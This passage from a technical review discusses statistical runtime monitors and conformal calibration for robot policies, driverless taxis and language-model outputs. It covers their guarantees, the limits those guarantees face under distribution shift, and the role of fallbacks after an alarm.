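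Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a monitor called FIPER for robots that learn from demonstrations. It gives an alarm when recent observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually uncertain. Römer and colleagues state that their theorem limits false alarms only, and that a limit on missed failures would require failure data. They compared three ways of setting the thresholds, averaged over five tasks:

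| Threshold | Does the theorem cover it? | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Band that varies over the run | Yes | 72 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Separate quantile at each time | No | 91 per cent | 35 per cent |

The threshold that caught the most failures has no guarantee of either kind. It also gave the earliest warnings, at about 30 per cent of the maximum run length, against 45 to 47 per cent for the other two. FIPER is a useful detector, but the 91 per cent was measured on these tasks and is not a certified rate.

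Even the false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than its nominal limits suggest. Those limits ranged from 1 to 10 per cent in these tests, but the two thresholds the guarantee covers gave false alarms on 13 and 16 per cent of successful runs, probably because many test runs used altered objects or starting positions, which the theorem excludes. Each of the two real-world tasks also had only ten calibration runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1 per cent.

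*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and for departures from normal progress on a task. They need no failure data, which makes them practical for new robots. But without failure data or some assumption about what failures look like, nobody can calculate how many failures the monitors will miss.

### When conditions change

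If the mix of crashes shifts by a total variation distance of t after calibration, the miss rate rises by at most t. This bound is more useful here than it was for the crash rate, because the service applies it to crash trips alone. For a policy with 100 crashes per million trips, a t of 0.01 adds at most one missed crash per million trips. But the service would struggle to show that t is small. Crashes occur on only 0.0001 of this policy's trips, so a total variation distance of 0.0001 over all trips is enough to replace every crash with a new kind.

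Reweighting the calibration cases, as in importance sampling, works when the frequencies of known conditions change and the developer knows by how much. Priye and colleagues tested it on a classifier that directs users' requests to the right service and declines when unsure, with a target precision of 90 per cent. When requests outside the classifier's scope rose to 30 per cent of traffic, precision fell to 75.3 per cent. Exact weights raised it to 93.5 per cent, but the classifier then handled only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated weights it handled 68.7 per cent, but precision was 86.7 per cent, below the target.

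Weights based on inputs can't help if the same inputs start to have different outcomes. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. When they changed 5 per cent, recalibration with fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3 per cent, and the system handled about half the requests. At 10 per cent, the system could no longer certify any answers. A separate alarm for such changes detected a 2.5 per cent change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time.

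Language models can fail much more badly on new data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set confidence thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions. The system withheld answers below the threshold, and the target was an average error of at most 10 per cent among the rest. It missed this target on 14 of 16 transfers. An adaptive method that moves the threshold after each outcome also missed it on 14, at all seven step sizes.

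No choice of threshold could have made these transfers easy, because the models' average error on the new data was between 40 and 84 per cent. Let μ be the average error if the system withholds nothing. To bring the error among the remaining answers down to α, any method must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. At best, every withheld answer was completely wrong, and each one removes at most one unit of error from the total. With a target of 10 per cent, the minimum is a third of all answers when μ is 40 per cent, and 82 per cent when μ is 84 per cent.

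The result for the adaptive method is weaker evidence than it seems because the method's rule, as printed, lowers the confidence threshold when errors are too frequent, which makes the system answer more often. A rule that raised the threshold instead might do better, though it would still have to withhold the minimum number of answers.

Kotte also tried a monitor that gives an answer only when the accumulated evidence shows that errors are under control. It met the target on all 16 transfers, and on easier data it still gave 65 to 97 per cent of answers. It needed feedback on whether the answers it withheld were right. Kotte proves that, without this feedback, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. For the taxi service, full feedback would mean finding out, after every emergency stop, whether the policy would have crashed.

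### When a new policy causes the change

A software update can break exchangeability even if the city stays the same, because a different policy gets into different situations. Prinster and colleagues use the one part of this change that the developer knows exactly, which is how likely each policy is to choose each action. They begin with a policy that already meets the target α. The new policy may make an action more likely than the old one did, but only up to a factor β (before a final rescaling). They raise β in small steps. At each step, they reweight the old policy's data to estimate the new policy's loss and add an allowance for the next, unseen case. They stop before the total exceeds α. The expected loss is then at most

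α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where s measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different.

In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecular design. Without the method, more than 80 per cent of its proposals eventually violated the constraints. The method kept the violation rate under control. Setting the limit somewhat above 60 per cent produced slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. This is good evidence that the method can control common, tolerable failures.

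For a target of one in a million, the formula is much less helpful. The allowance for the next case is at least 1/(N + 1) of the maximum loss, so the service again needs at least 999,999 calibration trips. If changing one trip typically moved β by 0.1 per cent, the second term alone would allow about 1,000 crashes per million trips. Computing the exact weights also takes too much computing power, so the experiments used approximations. The service would also have to start with a policy that already meets its target, which is what it has been trying to establish.

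Prinster and colleagues also assume that the situations the policy faces keep the same distribution. Pedestrians, however, react to cars. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow for such reactions. Their car keeps a certain distance from each pedestrian's predicted path, and conformal prediction on runs with the current plan shows how large the prediction errors are. Before changing the plan, they enlarge the distance:

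new radius ≥ calibrated radius + L × (largest change in the car's controls).

Here L is the furthest a pedestrian could move in response to one unit of change in the controls. The new plan and the new radius depend on each other, so the program has to find a pair that satisfies the inequality.

The method needs an initial plan that is known to be safe and a valid value for L. A valid L is hard to find when people make yes-or-no decisions. If a pedestrian waits for a car travelling at 31 kilometres an hour but steps out in front of one travelling at 30, a tiny change in the plan moves that pedestrian by several metres.

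Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian with a coverage target of 90 per cent and 1,000 runs per update. With the added term, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region as often as required, while the car's safety distance shrank and its route improved. When they recalibrated after each update but left the term out, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds before it recovered. In a second test, with quadcopters, no method had a collision, so the test could not show a difference in safety. With their correction for limited data, 1,000 runs can't support a failure rate below 3.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A failure rate of one in a million would again take about 1.5 trillion runs, this time for every update.

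A follow-up by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, includes an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. In essence, a vehicle must stay to the right of a line, but its model has left and right reversed. During calibration, the controller always commands "left", so the vehicle moves right and every run is safe. Conformal prediction converts the model's error in these runs into a safety margin. The new controller commands "right" to keep that margin from the line, so the vehicle moves left and crosses it. A larger margin would not help, because the controller would steer harder and the model's error would grow too.

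### What happens after the alarm?

A warning prevents a crash only if the system has something safer to do. Tabbara and colleagues study a controller that switches to a learned fallback when a conformal lower bound on the fallback's safety reaches zero. The fallback can fail too, and switching at new moments leads to situations the calibration runs did not include. In a second stage, Tabbara and colleagues therefore run the complete system from fresh starting points and calibrate again on whole runs.

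For the taxi service, the second stage tests the policy, monitor and fallback together. The monitor can make the system more likely to pass, but certifying at most one crash per million trips with 95 per cent confidence still takes 3.0 million trips without a crash, as it did for the policy alone.

Let p be the policy's crash rate without a monitor, m the miss rate, and f the chance that the fallback fails after a correct warning. Let a be the share of trips with a false alarm and g the chance that a needless intervention causes a serious crash. The crash rate of the whole system is then about

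p × [m + (1 − m)f] + a × g.

With 100 crashes per million trips, a miss rate of 1 per cent and a fallback that fails one time in ten, the first part is 10.9 crashes per million. If 1 per cent of trips have a false alarm and one needless stop in 10,000 causes a serious crash, the second part adds another crash per million, which uses up the whole target. The operators of a fleet with half a million rides a week would also have to handle about 5,000 false alarms a week.

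How much a monitor can add therefore depends heavily on whether the agent has a safe fallback when the alarm comes. A driverless taxi can often brake to a halt at little risk on a quiet city street, but stopping in a live freeway lane may be more dangerous than carrying on. A language-model agent can hold a payment or a file deletion until a person approves it, which is a good fallback if the delay does no harm. If the alarm comes after the agent has sent the money, there may be no fallback left.

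Where no fallback exists, the monitor can't reduce the chance of the first failure, but it may prevent repeats. At half a million rides a week, a crash with a one-in-a-million chance per ride happens about every two weeks. If the service recognises the cause after the first crash and suspends similar trips, it can avoid most later crashes. This depends on engineers working out which trips are similar, which a conformal threshold doesn't identify.
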